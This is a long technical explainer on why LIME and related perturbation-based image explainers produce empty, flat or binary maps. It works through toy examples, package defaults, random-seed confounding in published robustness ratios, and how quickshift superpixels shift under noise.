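# Why LIME and other perturbation-based explainers can return empty, flat or binary maps when an image changes slightly

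## How LIME explains an image, and what a failed explanation looks like

An image classifier is a model that takes a picture and returns a score for each class it has learned, such as a probability of 0.9 that the picture contains a lion, but no explanation of the score. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, finds which parts of a particular picture the score depends on. It hides parts of the picture, records how the score changes, and gives each part a number for its importance, all without access to the inside of the classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* and tried it on text and photographs. For a photograph, the usual output is a map, which is a copy of the picture in which the important parts stand out.

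Perturbation-based explainers work by hiding or altering parts of the input, and LIME is probably the best known. Their maps are sometimes blank, sometimes show every part as equally important, and sometimes mark a few parts fully and the rest not at all. A map can also change considerably after an edit to the image so small that the classifier's score hardly moves. The map alone rarely reveals the cause, because several of the steps that produce it can lead to the same map.

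### From picture to map

LIME starts by dividing the picture into d superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels that it treats as single features. Ribeiro's original LIME package for Python does this with the quickshift algorithm. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) explain in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that quickshift treats each pixel as a point in five dimensions, three for colour and two for position, and looks for places where the points crowd together. One of their example pictures has 72 superpixels.

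LIME then generates masks, which are lists of d zeros and ones, where 1 keeps a superpixel and 0 hides it. With 72 superpixels there are about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible masks, so LIME can only use a sample. The package chooses each 0 or 1 independently with equal probability, so a typical mask hides about half of the superpixels. The exception is the first mask, which is all ones and reproduces the original picture.

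A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so hiding a superpixel really means painting something over it. The fill is whatever goes there. By default the package paints each hidden superpixel in its own mean colour, and the user can choose a single fixed colour instead. (The comment in the code describes the default as the mean colour of the image. The code itself computes the mean patch by patch.)

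The package then runs the classifier on every masked picture and stores the response, which is the score for the class being explained. If that class is "lion", a response of 0.2 means the classifier gives "lion" a probability of 0.2 for that masked picture, even if another class now scores higher.

The explanation is supposed to be local, meaning that it should describe how the classifier behaves near the original picture. For this reason each masked picture gets a sample weight, which is how much it counts in the fit that follows. Garreau and Mardaoui show that the default weight depends only on the share t of superpixels that the mask hides:

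$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The expression 1 − √(1 − t) is the cosine distance between the mask and the mask of all ones. The kernel width, ν, controls how fast the weight falls as the mask hides more of the picture. At the default width of 0.25, a mask that hides a tenth of the superpixels has a weight of 0.98, one that hides half has 0.50, and one that hides all of them has about 0.0003.

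What remains is to fit a surrogate, a simple linear model that takes the masks as inputs and tries to reproduce the responses. The package picks the surrogate that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j^2$$

Here n is the number of masked pictures and i indexes them. The entry z_ij is 1 if mask i keeps superpixel j and 0 if the mask hides it, y_i is the response to masked picture i, and π_i is that picture's sample weight. The intercept β₀ is the surrogate's estimate for a picture with everything hidden. The coefficient β_j is the surrogate's score for superpixel j, which LIME uses as its measure of importance. A coefficient of 0.3 means that, in the surrogate, keeping the superpixel adds 0.3 to the response. The second sum is the penalty, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero with strength λ. Because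 it penalises squared coefficients, this is a ridge regression. The lasso penalises absolute values instead, and can set some coefficients exactly to zero.

Finally, the package's display function turns the coefficients into a picture. It marks the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, up to five, and leaves the rest unmarked.

### A case small enough to do by hand

Suppose an image has three superpixels, and a classifier returns 0.9 whenever superpixel 1 is visible and 0.1 otherwise. There are only eight possible masks, so LIME doesn't need to sample them.

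| Superpixel 1 | Superpixel 2 | Superpixel 3 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

If all eight rows have the same sample weight and the penalty is zero, the least-squares coefficient of a superpixel is the mean response over the four masks that keep it minus the mean over the four that hide it, because each combination occurs exactly once. For superpixel 1, that is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For superpixel 2, the four masks that keep it have responses 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.5, and the four that hide it have the same mean, so its coefficient is 0. The coefficient of superpixel 3 is also 0, and the intercept is 0.1. The surrogate 0.1 + 0.8z₁ reproduces all eight responses exactly, so no other coefficients can fit better.

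Garreau and Mardaoui prove a general version of this result. When the kernel is so wide that all masks have equal weight, and the sample is large, a superpixel's coefficient approaches twice the difference between the mean response when that superpixel is present and the overall mean response. In this example, that is 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8, the same value as before.

### The settings of the original package

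In practice, LIME uses unequal weights, a penalty and a random sample, and the exact values matter for any comparison. The current package also differs somewhat from the 2016 paper's method, so two people who report using LIME may have run rather different procedures.

| Step | Default in the LIME package | As Ribeiro and colleagues described it |
|---|---|---|
| Superpixels | quickshift (kernel size 4, maximum distance 200, ratio 0.2) | any standard algorithm |
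| Masks | 1,000, with a fair coin for each superpixel | first a random number of superpixels to keep, then a random choice of which |
| Fill | mean colour of each superpixel | grey |
| Distance | cosine distance between masks | L2 (straight-line) distance for images |
| Kernel width | 0.25 | a free parameter |
| Fit | ridge with penalty 1, all superpixels included | lasso to select K superpixels, then least squares without a penalty |
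| Display | at most 5 superpixels, positive coefficients only | positive superpixels, with K = 10 in the photographic example |

The package's LIME documentation confirms the sample size, the cosine distance, the kernel width, the use of ridge regression and the display settings. The penalty of 1 and the quickshift parameters are in the source code.

Xplique, an explanation library from the DEEL project, departs further from these values. It draws only 150 masks by default and uses Euclidean distance. An earlier version of the DEEL documentation sets the kernel width at 45 and warns that a width unsuited to the input size pushes all the weights close to zero. The width must also suit the distance measure, so 45 would be far too large for cosine distances, which never exceed 1 here, and 0.25 would be far too small for Euclidean distances between whole photographs.

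### Empty, flat and binary maps

A map is empty if it marks no superpixel or if its coefficients are all practically zero. These conditions usually occur together, but either can occur alone. If every superpixel lowers the score for the class, all the coefficients are negative and the default display marks nothing, even though the fit may have found strong effects. The display function also accepts any coefficient above zero, however small, so meaningless coefficients around 0.0001 can still produce a picture with five clearly marked regions. Telling whether a map is empty therefore requires checking the coefficients.

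An empty map can be correct. If the classifier in the small example returned 0.9 for all eight masks, all three coefficients would be zero, which would accurately describe its responses. It is less clear whether they would also accurately describe what the classifier uses. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that the coefficient of an important superpixel can be close to zero when the fill resembles what it replaces. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro", which the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain. The package's default fill replaces a sepia patch with its mean colour, which is still sepia, so the map for such a model would probably be empty.

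A flat map is one in which all coefficients are nearly equal, so no region stands out. Very different classifiers can produce one. Suppose the response rises in equal steps from 0.1 to 0.9 as more of the three superpixels become visible. Each coefficient is then 0.27, and the surrogate fits perfectly. Now suppose the classifier returns 0.9 only when all three superpixels are visible, and 0.1 for the other seven masks. The mean response is 0.3 when a given superpixel is visible and 0.1 when it is hidden, so each coefficient is 0.2. The two maps look the same, but R², the share of the variation in the responses that the surrogate accounts for, is 1 for the first classifier and 0.43 for the second. The package returns R² with every explanation.

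The second classifier is a small example of a case that Garreau and Mardaoui worked out in general. They took a detector that returns 1 if all the pixels of a given shape are bright enough and 0 otherwise, and ran the package on a handwritten digit five times, with 1,000 masks each time. When the shape was spread over p superpixels, each of them received a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1), as their theory predicts. For ten superpixels, the formula gives about 0.002, which is hard to tell from zero. The flat map would then look empty, even though the detector depends entirely on those ten patches.

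In a binary map, each region is either fully marked or not marked at all. This is the least reliable sign of failure, because a binary map may be correct for a model that relies on one region. In the worked example, the coefficients are 0.8, 0 and 0, so the map should mark only superpixel 1. A map can also look binary because of how it is drawn. The package's default display returns a mask of zeros and ones, even when the underlying coefficients vary smoothly from 0.01 to 0.3. DIANNA, a Python library that wraps LIME, lets users choose between such discretised masks and the underlying scores. A binary map indicates a faulty explanation only when the scores themselves fall into two groups and the model is known to draw on more than one region.

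### Three reasons for a map to change

If the classifier stays the same, a map can still change because the random seed, the image or the settings changed. People often confuse these causes, especially when they explain an image and its noisy copy once each and attribute the whole difference to the noise.

The seed is the number that fixes the explainer's random draws. A new seed gives different masks for the same image, and therefore different responses and coefficients. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) explained one image with two seeds and 16,384 masks, sixteen times the package's default, and the explanations had a Jaccard index below 0.4. (The Jaccard index is the number of items two sets share divided by the number that occur in either, so 1 means identical.) Their analysis uses a weight based on squared Euclidean distance, which falls much faster than the package's cosine version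 at the same kernel width, so the figure may not carry over to a default run. The effect is still real, and a change in the image can't explain it, because both runs used the same one.

A changed image is the most interesting case because it may reveal something about the classifier. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) starts from earlier work by Ghorbani and colleagues, who found small changes to an image that substantially altered the explanation without changing the prediction. It also cites 2018 experiments by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, which measured this kind of sensitivity for LIME and related methods. A small change to the pixels can affect a LIME map in several ways. It can shift the classifier's responses, but it can also move the borders of the superpixels and change the mean colours used as fill.

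Altered settings include everything in the table above, and the kernel width alone can change which masks have any influence on the fit.

It is hard to keep the randomness fixed while changing the image. In the LIME package, `random_seed` controls only the segmentation, while `random_state`, which the user sets when creating the explainer, controls the masks. If the user leaves `random_seed` unset, the package draws one from the same random stream as the masks, so a new `random_state` can also change the superpixels. The stream continues from one call to the next, so a second explanation from the same explainer uses different masks even for the same image. Creating a new explainer with the same `random_state` solves this only if the number of superpixels stays the same. If noise turns 72 superpixels into 75, the package splits the same sequence of random numbers into rows of a different length,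 and practically every mask changes. A fair test therefore has to compare how much the explanation changes between the original and noisy images with how much it changes across several seeds on the original image.

### Related methods

Lin and colleagues divide explainers into removal-based methods, which include LIME, and gradient-based methods. Removal-based methods differ in what they replace the removed parts of the image with and in how they turn the model's responses into scores.

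Occlusion hides one region at a time and records how far the model's response drops from its value on the full image. It needs no surrogate and no random masks, but it doesn't measure the effect of hiding two regions together.

RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) scores each pixel by the model's average response over random masks that keep that pixel. Each mask starts as a coarse grid of zeros and ones, which RISE enlarges with smooth edges and shifts by a random amount. RISE therefore needs no superpixels, and its maps are smooth. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that the score is exactly this average only if one ignores the mask values between zero and one that the smoothing creates.

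Like LIME, KernelSHAP fits a linear surrogate, but it uses no penalty and weights the samples so that the coefficients are Shapley values. The Shapley value of a superpixel is the average change in the response when that superpixel is added to those already visible, taken over every order in which the superpixels could be added. In the notation of Tan and colleagues, a mask that keeps k of d superpixels has the weight (d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k)), where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d. This formula gives the most weight to masks that keep nearly all or nearly none of the superpixels.

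These definitions give different numbers for the same eight responses. The table shows the results for the classifier that needs only superpixel 1 and the one that needs all three. LIME uses equal weights and no penalty here, and RISE is simplified to whole superpixels.

| Method | Needs superpixel 1 only | Needs all three |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Occlusion | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
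| RISE | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.27, 0.27, 0.27 |

RISE gives a score of 0.5 to superpixels that have no effect, because it averages responses without subtracting anything. A practically zero coefficient is a warning sign in LIME, but the equivalent in RISE is a map in which every pixel has nearly the same score, whatever that score is.

A gradient-based map uses the derivatives of the model's score with respect to the pixels, which measure how much the score would change if each pixel changed by a tiny amount. The plain version takes the derivatives at the original picture, and SmoothGrad, a common variant, averages them over many noisy copies. Computing them requires access to the model's internals. The eight responses in the worked example don't determine them, because a score can be insensitive to tiny changes in a patch and still drop sharply when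 the whole patch is removed. Garreau and Mardaoui found that for models that vary smoothly with their input, LIME's coefficients can resemble the output of integrated gradients, another gradient-based method, summed over each superpixel.

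## What happens to explanations when noise is added to an image

Much of LIME's reputation for fragile maps comes from a short workshop paper, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, in which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) examined whether explainers give similar explanations for similar inputs. They wanted this similarity for two reasons. First, an explanation meant to hold around a point should stay roughly constant near it. Second, a simple surrogate can replace the complex model, at least for nearby inputs, only if the surrogate doesn't change from one neighbour to the next.

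They compared seven explainers. LIME, occlusion and SHAP (the family that includes KernelSHAP) are perturbation-based. The other four use the network's internal computations. Saliency maps show the plain gradient, and gradient × input multiplies it by the pixel values. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score backwards through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer until it reaches the pixels.

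### Noisy digits

The best-known part of the paper uses MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola took one test digit and made three noisy copies by adding a small random number from a bell curve (Gaussian noise) to every pixel. The classifier's probability for the predicted class barely changed, but the maps changed considerably, most visibly those from LIME and occlusion. A companion paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), includes the same demonstration, in which the probability changed by at most 0.0001.

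Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's conference poster for the companion paper gives ratios for a handwritten 7. Each ratio is the size of the change in the map divided by the size of the change in the image.

| Explainer | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.91 |
| LRP | 1.35 |
| Gradient × input | 1.36 |
| Saliency | 1.45 |
| Occlusion | 1.66 |
| LIME | 6.23 |

LIME is far from the rest, while occlusion is only slightly above saliency. The comparison covers a single digit, but it hardly looks like a split between perturbation-based and gradient-based methods. The poster's MNIST results don't include SHAP, and the text of the workshop paper doesn't discuss any image results for it, so the evidence against perturbation methods on images comes from LIME and occlusion.

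Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute LIME's result to its sparse superpixel output. They don't elaborate, but some arithmetic makes this plausible. LIME gives all the pixels in a superpixel the same score, so its map changes in blocks. If a block of 100 pixels goes from 0 to 1, the straight-line distance between the old and new maps is √100 = 10, compared with 1 for a single pixel. Noise can also move the borders between superpixels, which puts some pixels in a different block.

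The steady probability is weaker evidence than it seems that the noise left the classifier's response unchanged. In the poster, the probability of the 7 is 1.0000, and a probability that close to 1 hardly moves even when the raw scores behind it do. In a model with two classes, a lead of 10 in the raw scores gives a probability of 0.99995, and a lead of 12 gives 0.99999. LIME also fits its surrogate to masked images, about which the classifier may be much less certain. If the two classes have equal scores, raising one score by 0.5 moves its probability from 0.50 to 0.62. Noise that doesn't visibly change the probability for the full image could therefore still change the classifier outputs that LIME uses to build its map.

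### Searching for the worst nearby image

Three noisy copies may easily miss the change that affects an explainer most. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore also searched for it, using a measure they took from calculus, the local Lipschitz estimate:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \frac{\lVert E(x) - E(x') \rVert_2}{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2}$$

E(x) is the map for image x, written as a list of numbers, and B_ε(x) is the set of images within a radius ε of x. The double bars stand for straight-line distance. An estimate of 5 means that some nearby image has a map that differs from the original map by five times as much as the two images differ. The two authors set ε to 0.1 and, to make the search easier, let each pixel change independently by up to that amount. They use the estimate only to rank methods and don't say what value counts as good.

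LIME has no usable derivative with respect to the pixels, so the search couldn't use gradients. It used Bayesian optimisation instead, which chooses each new candidate based on the results so far. Each search was limited to 200 calls for most explainers but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. Across 100 MNIST test images, all the methods reacted strongly to small changes, LIME most of all.

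The unequal budgets don't explain that result, because a shorter search usually finds a smaller maximum, which by itself should have made LIME look more stable. But they do make the size of the gap hard to interpret. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and neither 40 nor 200 tries can cover the possible changes to them. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) revisits the choice of search for text classifiers and reports that earlier stability tests of LIME on text followed a procedure similar to TextFooler, a popular algorithm for attacking such classifiers.

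The same workshop paper, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, also has results for tables of data, where the method with the higher worst ratio depends on the example. For one record in the Boston housing data, the worst ratio was 18.17 for LIME and 6.98 for SHAP. In COMPAS, a set of criminal-risk scores, most variables are categories, so the paper compared only pairs of real records among about 600. The worst ratio was 0.67 for LIME and 3.63 for SHAP.

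### Gradient-based maps change too

The last experiment used 224 × 224 pixel photographs and a ResNet, a deep image classifier. The search was too slow at that size to run on many images, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tried only a few. In their example, a picture of a bull mastiff, the search found a version that looks almost identical to the original to the human eye. Its probability is nearly the same, 0.7307 instead of 0.7308, but its saliency map is markedly different.

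In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou had already built such images on purpose for gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a related decomposition method. Ordinary noise can also change explanations. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a test that added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. At low noise levels, the classifier's accuracy fell only slightly, but the correlation between the old and new explanations dropped sharply.

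Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that perturbation-based methods are more prone to instability than gradient-based ones, which they found unsurprising. They were less sure that an explanation should always be stable. If a classifier relies on background noise, and on different parts of it in different images, someone debugging the classifier would want the map to show that, even if the map then changes from one image to the next. Someone who wants to learn about the object in the image would rather see only the parts on which the classifier relies consistently.

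### How new masks inflate the ratio

In the 2018 papers, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola don't say whether they fixed LIME's seed or its superpixels. This is a problem for the LIME result because, if the seed wasn't fixed, the two maps in the ratio would have differed somewhat even for identical images.

Write E(x, s) for the map of image x with seed s. The measured ratio then has an upper limit with two parts:

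$$\frac{\lVert E(x,s)-E(x',s')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert} \le \frac{\lVert E(x,s)-E(x',s)\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert} + \frac{\lVert E(x',s)-E(x',s')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

Only the first part depends on how the explainer reacts to the changed image. The second part comes from changing only the seed, but the formula still divides it by the distance between the images. If changing the seed alone moves a map by 0.1, the ratio is 10 with noise of size 0.01 and 100 with noise of size 0.001. LIME therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant when the seed is not fixed. The estimate depends on how close to the original image the search samples, and because the search keeps the largest ratio it finds, it also tends to keep the draw of masks that changes the map most.

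It is unclear how badly this affected the 2018 figures. In the MNIST search, each pixel could change by up to 0.1, and a random image from that range lies at a distance of about 1.6 from the original. At that distance, a difference of 0.1 between seeds would add only about 0.06 to the ratio. To produce a ratio of 6, changing the seed would have to move the map by about 10, which is what happens when a single superpixel of 100 pixels goes from unmarked to fully marked. This is plausible because the companion paper uses only 100 samples per LIME explanation unless it states otherwise. That is a tenth of the current package's default and should produce about three times as much seed noise, since random error in a fit shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size.

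The paper's opening example doesn't rule out the random seed as a cause of unstable explanations. On a synthetic data set with two variables, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier and unstable ones for a small neural network. A linear surrogate can fit a linear classifier well from almost any sample, so a new seed would also have made little difference in that case. A curved decision boundary makes LIME more sensitive to both the location of the input and the choice of samples.

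Occlusion is more informative because it uses no random masks. Its maps changed because the image changed, and so did the saliency map of the bull mastiff, so the objection does not apply to these results. It is still uncertain how much of the gap between LIME (6.23) and occlusion (1.66) on the poster came from the noise.

### Later tests of noise and seeds

Researchers soon measured the effect of the random seed alone, mostly on tabular data. *S-LIME* (2021) reports running LIME 100 times on one record from a breast-cancer data set, with the lasso choosing five features each time. Only three features came up consistently. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) had already suggested fixing the seed or sampling deterministically as a remedy.

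Papers nonetheless often used the same name for both kinds of instability. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) defines stability as agreement between repeated calls on the same input, and describes the robustness that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola studied as "a similar notion". Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, listed small image changes and random sampling as separate sources of instability, but cited the 2018 result as evidence for the first without asking whether random sampling had contributed to it. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, cited the same 2018 paper when they left LIME and SHAP out of their experiments because of "known instability". They cited it again for leaving out saliency and gradient × input on similar grounds.

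More recent definitions of stability also group different causes of change together. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, puts changes in the input, the sampling and repeated runs under a single "stability issue". *ABLE* (2025) requires that neither minor noise nor a new seed should change an explanation much. This is a reasonable requirement, but users can't tell from a low score on such a test whether to fix the explainer's sensitivity to noise or its sensitivity to the seed.

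*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) includes the control that the image experiments lack, but for text. It first measures how much LIME's explanations vary when the text is unchanged, then tests whether small rewordings that keep the meaning can change them by more than that.

Papers that repeat the 2018 image test with the same control for LIME are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. *There is More to Attention* (2025), a paper on vision transformers (image classifiers that process a picture as a sequence of patches), reuses the 2018 ratio and adds a second measure that penalises an explanation for changing when the model's behaviour hasn't. Neither formula has a term for the seed. Since a new seed can change the explanation while the model stays the same, both would count seed noise against LIME. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives a definition that is less vulnerable to this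 problem, because it takes the largest change in the explanation within a given radius without dividing by the change in the image. A seed difference of 0.1 can then add at most 0.1 to the result, however little noise is added to the image.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) sets an upper bound on the change in an explanation, proportional to the change in the input. The bound is zero when the input doesn't change, so LIME violates it whenever a new seed gives a different map for the same image. The bound can therefore apply to LIME only when the seed is fixed and the superpixels don't move.

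Other recent noise tests cover explainers that don't have LIME's problem. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) measures average sensitivity to input noise and finds Ra-NEM the most robust of the methods it compares, ahead of the gradient-based Grad-CAM++. Ra-NEM trains a second network to produce the map in one pass, so it doesn't fit a new surrogate to random masks for every image. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) studies how the way a classifier is trained affects the stability of its gradient maps, and leaves open whether its findings extend to LIME and SHAP.

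The best recent figures for LIME on images measure only the effect of changing the random seed. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports a test with ten LIME runs on each of 100 images, using the same superpixels but new masks in each run. Agreement was measured with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all runs rank the superpixels identically and 0 when they don't agree at all. For the ten superpixels with the largest average scores, LIME reached 0.889, and two variants that fill hidden regions with generated content reached 0.852 and 0.723. With ten runs, a W of 0.889 corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.88 between pairs of runs. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) defines consistency in nearly the same way, as the average rank correlation between runs with the same image and superpixels.

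An agreement of 0.889 is much higher than the Jaccard index below 0.4 that Tan and colleagues found between two seeds, but they used a sharper sample weight and a different measure of agreement. Neither figure can correct the 2018 ratios, because those depend on how much the scores change, and two runs can rank the superpixels identically while their coefficients differ by a factor of two.

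## Dividing the image into regions

Unlike a new random seed, noise alters the image itself and can change the superpixels, in which case LIME scores different features. How easily this happens depends on the segmentation algorithm and its settings.

### How quickshift forms superpixels

The LIME package uses the version of quickshift in scikit-image, a Python library for image processing. Garreau (2022), in *How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation*, goes through its steps. Quickshift works in CIELAB, a way of writing colours in which distances roughly match visible differences. It multiplies the colour values by a colour ratio r. The squared distance D² between two pixels is the squared distance between their positions plus the squared distance between their scaled colours. With kernel size h, each pixel a gets a density:

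$$P(a) = \sum_{b \in W(a)} \exp\left(-\frac{D(a,b)^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

W(a) is a square window that reaches 3h pixels from a in each direction. Pixels in the middle of a large, evenly coloured patch have a high density because they have many neighbours of similar colour, while pixels in a thin line have a low density.

Quickshift then links each pixel to the nearest pixel in its window that has a higher density, with colour again counting towards the distance. It removes every link longer than the maximum distance. Each group of pixels that are still connected forms a superpixel with one peak, a pixel with no link to a denser one.

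The kernel size controls how many neighbours count towards a pixel's density. At LIME's value of 4, the window is 25 pixels wide. A neighbour of the same colour adds 0.61 to the density at a distance of 4 pixels and 0.01 at 12 pixels. By Garreau's rule of thumb, multiplying the kernel size or the maximum distance by κ divides the number of superpixels by about κ².

A larger colour ratio gives colour more weight relative to position, as VLFeat's *Quick shift superpixels*, a tutorial for another implementation, also explains. Suppose two neighbouring grey pixels differ by 10 units of lightness. LIME's ratio of 0.2 shrinks the difference to 2 units, so each pixel adds 0.88 times as much to the other's density as a pixel of identical colour would. At a ratio of 1, it would add only 0.04 times as much.

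The maximum distance limits how far apart two linked pixels can be. According to VLFeat, it could be infinite, in which case all the pixels would form a single tree. LIME sets it to 200, which never removes a link because no link can be longer than about 54. Two pixels in the same window are at most 17 pixels apart, and any two screen colours are at most about 52 units apart after multiplication by 0.2.

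At LIME's settings, quickshift can miss the boundary of a patch much smaller than the window, although Garreau observes that it seems always to find the boundaries between patches of different colours. Suppose a white square of 5 × 5 pixels lies on a black background. The pixel in the middle of the square has a density of about 22, since it has only 24 white neighbours, while the black pixel just outside has a density of about 83. The middle pixel therefore links to the background, 3 pixels and 20 colour units away, and the link has a length of about 20. Quickshift keeps this link, so the square and the background become one superpixel. At scikit-image's default maximum link length of 10, quickshift would remove the link and the square would be a separate superpixel.

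### Other ways to draw regions

scikit-image's *Comparison of segmentation and superpixel algorithms* runs four methods on the same photograph, reduced to 256 × 256 pixels. The table adds a fixed grid, whose squares don't depend on the picture at all.

| Method | How it draws the regions | What controls their number | Regions in the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | links each pixel to a denser one nearby | kernel size, maximum distance and the picture | 695 |
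| Felzenszwalb | joins neighbouring pixels that differ little | a scale setting and the local contrast | 194 |
| SLIC | groups pixels by colour and position, starting from a regular grid | the number requested (here 250) | 196 |
| Compact watershed | floods a map of the edges from a set of starting points | the number of starting points (here 250) | 256 |
| Fixed grid of 16-pixel squares | ignores the picture | the size of the squares | 256 |

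The number of regions depends on the settings. Quickshift produced 695 regions with a kernel size of 3 and a maximum distance of 6, and LIME's own settings would give far fewer. SLIC and compact watershed keep the number near a target, although SLIC missed it here by more than a fifth. Both also have a compactness setting that makes the regions more regularly shaped.

Felzenszwalb's algorithm can produce regions of very different sizes. VisuaLIME's *Image Segmentation*, a guide for another LIME package, warns that this makes the cosine distance between masks unsuitable. The distance counts every hidden superpixel equally, even though hiding the whole sky changes the image far more than hiding a speck.

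Noise can move the region boundaries in all of these methods except the grid. But a grid's squares cut across objects, so one square may contain part of a dog and part of the sofa behind it.

### Too few regions

With one superpixel, LIME can only give the classifier two pictures, the original and one with everything hidden. Even if it draws 1,000 masks, they only repeat those two. Every pixel then gets the same score, and the display marks either the whole picture or none of it. With two superpixels there are four possible pictures, but the map can have at most two different values. It is therefore binary however the classifier responds, and more samples cannot add detail.

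This happens most easily in small pictures. Garreau calculates that, with a maximum distance as large as LIME's, a flat area with pixel noise has on average about one density peak per 4(3h)² pixels, or one per 576 pixels at a kernel size h of 4. A flat picture of 224 × 224 pixels would therefore have about 87 superpixels, but one of 28 × 28 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, would have only one or two.

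The formula doesn't cover pixels near the border, which in such a small picture means every pixel, but the spacing between peaks still limits the number of superpixels. Two peaks must be more than 12 pixels apart horizontally or vertically, because otherwise the less dense one would link to a denser pixel and would not be a peak. A 28 × 28 picture can be divided into nine blocks, each at most 13 pixels wide and high. Each block can hold only one peak, so the digit has at most nine superpixels. A completely even picture of that size has exactly one, because the density rises towards the middle and all the links lead there. The density is lower near the edges because part of the window lies outside the picture.

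A smaller kernel produces more superpixels. At a kernel size of 1, Garreau's formula gives about 22 for the same 28 × 28 pixels. A small picture can also have few regions because it contains only a few things. One of scikit-image's tests checks that quickshift returns exactly four superpixels for a noisy picture of 20 × 21 pixels with four grey blocks.

Large plain images tend to end up with too many regions. In one of Garreau's examples, quickshift at scikit-image's default settings divides a fairly even area into 56 superpixels. This can make the map flat, because hiding any one region may hardly change the model's output.

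Even when the total number of regions looks reasonable, the object itself may have too few. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) shows a photograph in which LIME divided a skin lesion into only two parts but the surrounding skin into much smaller superpixels. The map could therefore show little about which part of the lesion mattered.

### When noise moves a boundary

Garreau's analysis also explains why a little noise can change the regions. In his model of a flat area, every pixel has the same colour plus a small random error. A pixel's own error affects every term in its density, but each neighbour's error affects only one, so the density depends mostly on how close the pixel's colour is to the average. The peaks are the pixels whose colours are closest to the average, and new noise moves them. The proof assumes a kernel size of at least 5, slightly above LIME's 4. In a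 perfectly flat area, quickshift breaks ties with small random numbers, so the segmentation seed determines where the peaks are.

Suppose a classifier relies only on an object of 100 pixels, which is a superpixel with a coefficient of 0.6. All the other coefficients are 0. Noise then makes the object merge with the background around it into a region of 1,000 pixels. Hiding the new region still hides the object, so its coefficient is again 0.6, but LIME now gives that score to 900 pixels that had a score of 0 before. The marked area is ten times as large, and the pixel map moves by

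$$0.6 \times \sqrt{900} = 18$$

The classifier and its reliance on the object have not changed. If the noise has a length of 2 (the straight-line distance between the two pictures), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's ratio is 9. That is higher than the 6.23 on their poster, although there is no evidence that regions of their digit merged in this way.

A superpixel boundary can also split an object. For a detector that responds only when a whole shape is visible, Garreau and Mardaoui's formula gives a coefficient of about 1 if the shape lies in one superpixel, and about 1/2 for each half if it lies in two. The two segmentations also produce lists of coefficients with different lengths, which must be converted to pixel maps before they can be compared.

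### A guarantee for fixed regions

If the regions don't move, there is a limit to how much the scores can change. Lin and colleagues prove it for Shapley values, occlusion and Banzhaf values. (The Banzhaf value of a region is the average change in the response when the region is added, with every combination of the other regions counting equally.) With a fixed division into d regions and a fill that doesn't depend on the picture, the scores φ(x) and φ(x′) for two pictures satisfy

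$$\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x') \rVert_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\, L\, \lVert x-x' \rVert_2$$

L is the model's Lipschitz constant, the largest possible change in the response per unit of change in the picture. If L is 0.5, two pictures at a distance of 0.1 have responses that differ by at most 0.05. The same limit applies when both pictures are covered with the same mask, because the hidden parts contain the same fill and only the visible parts can differ, so masking never increases the distance between the pictures.

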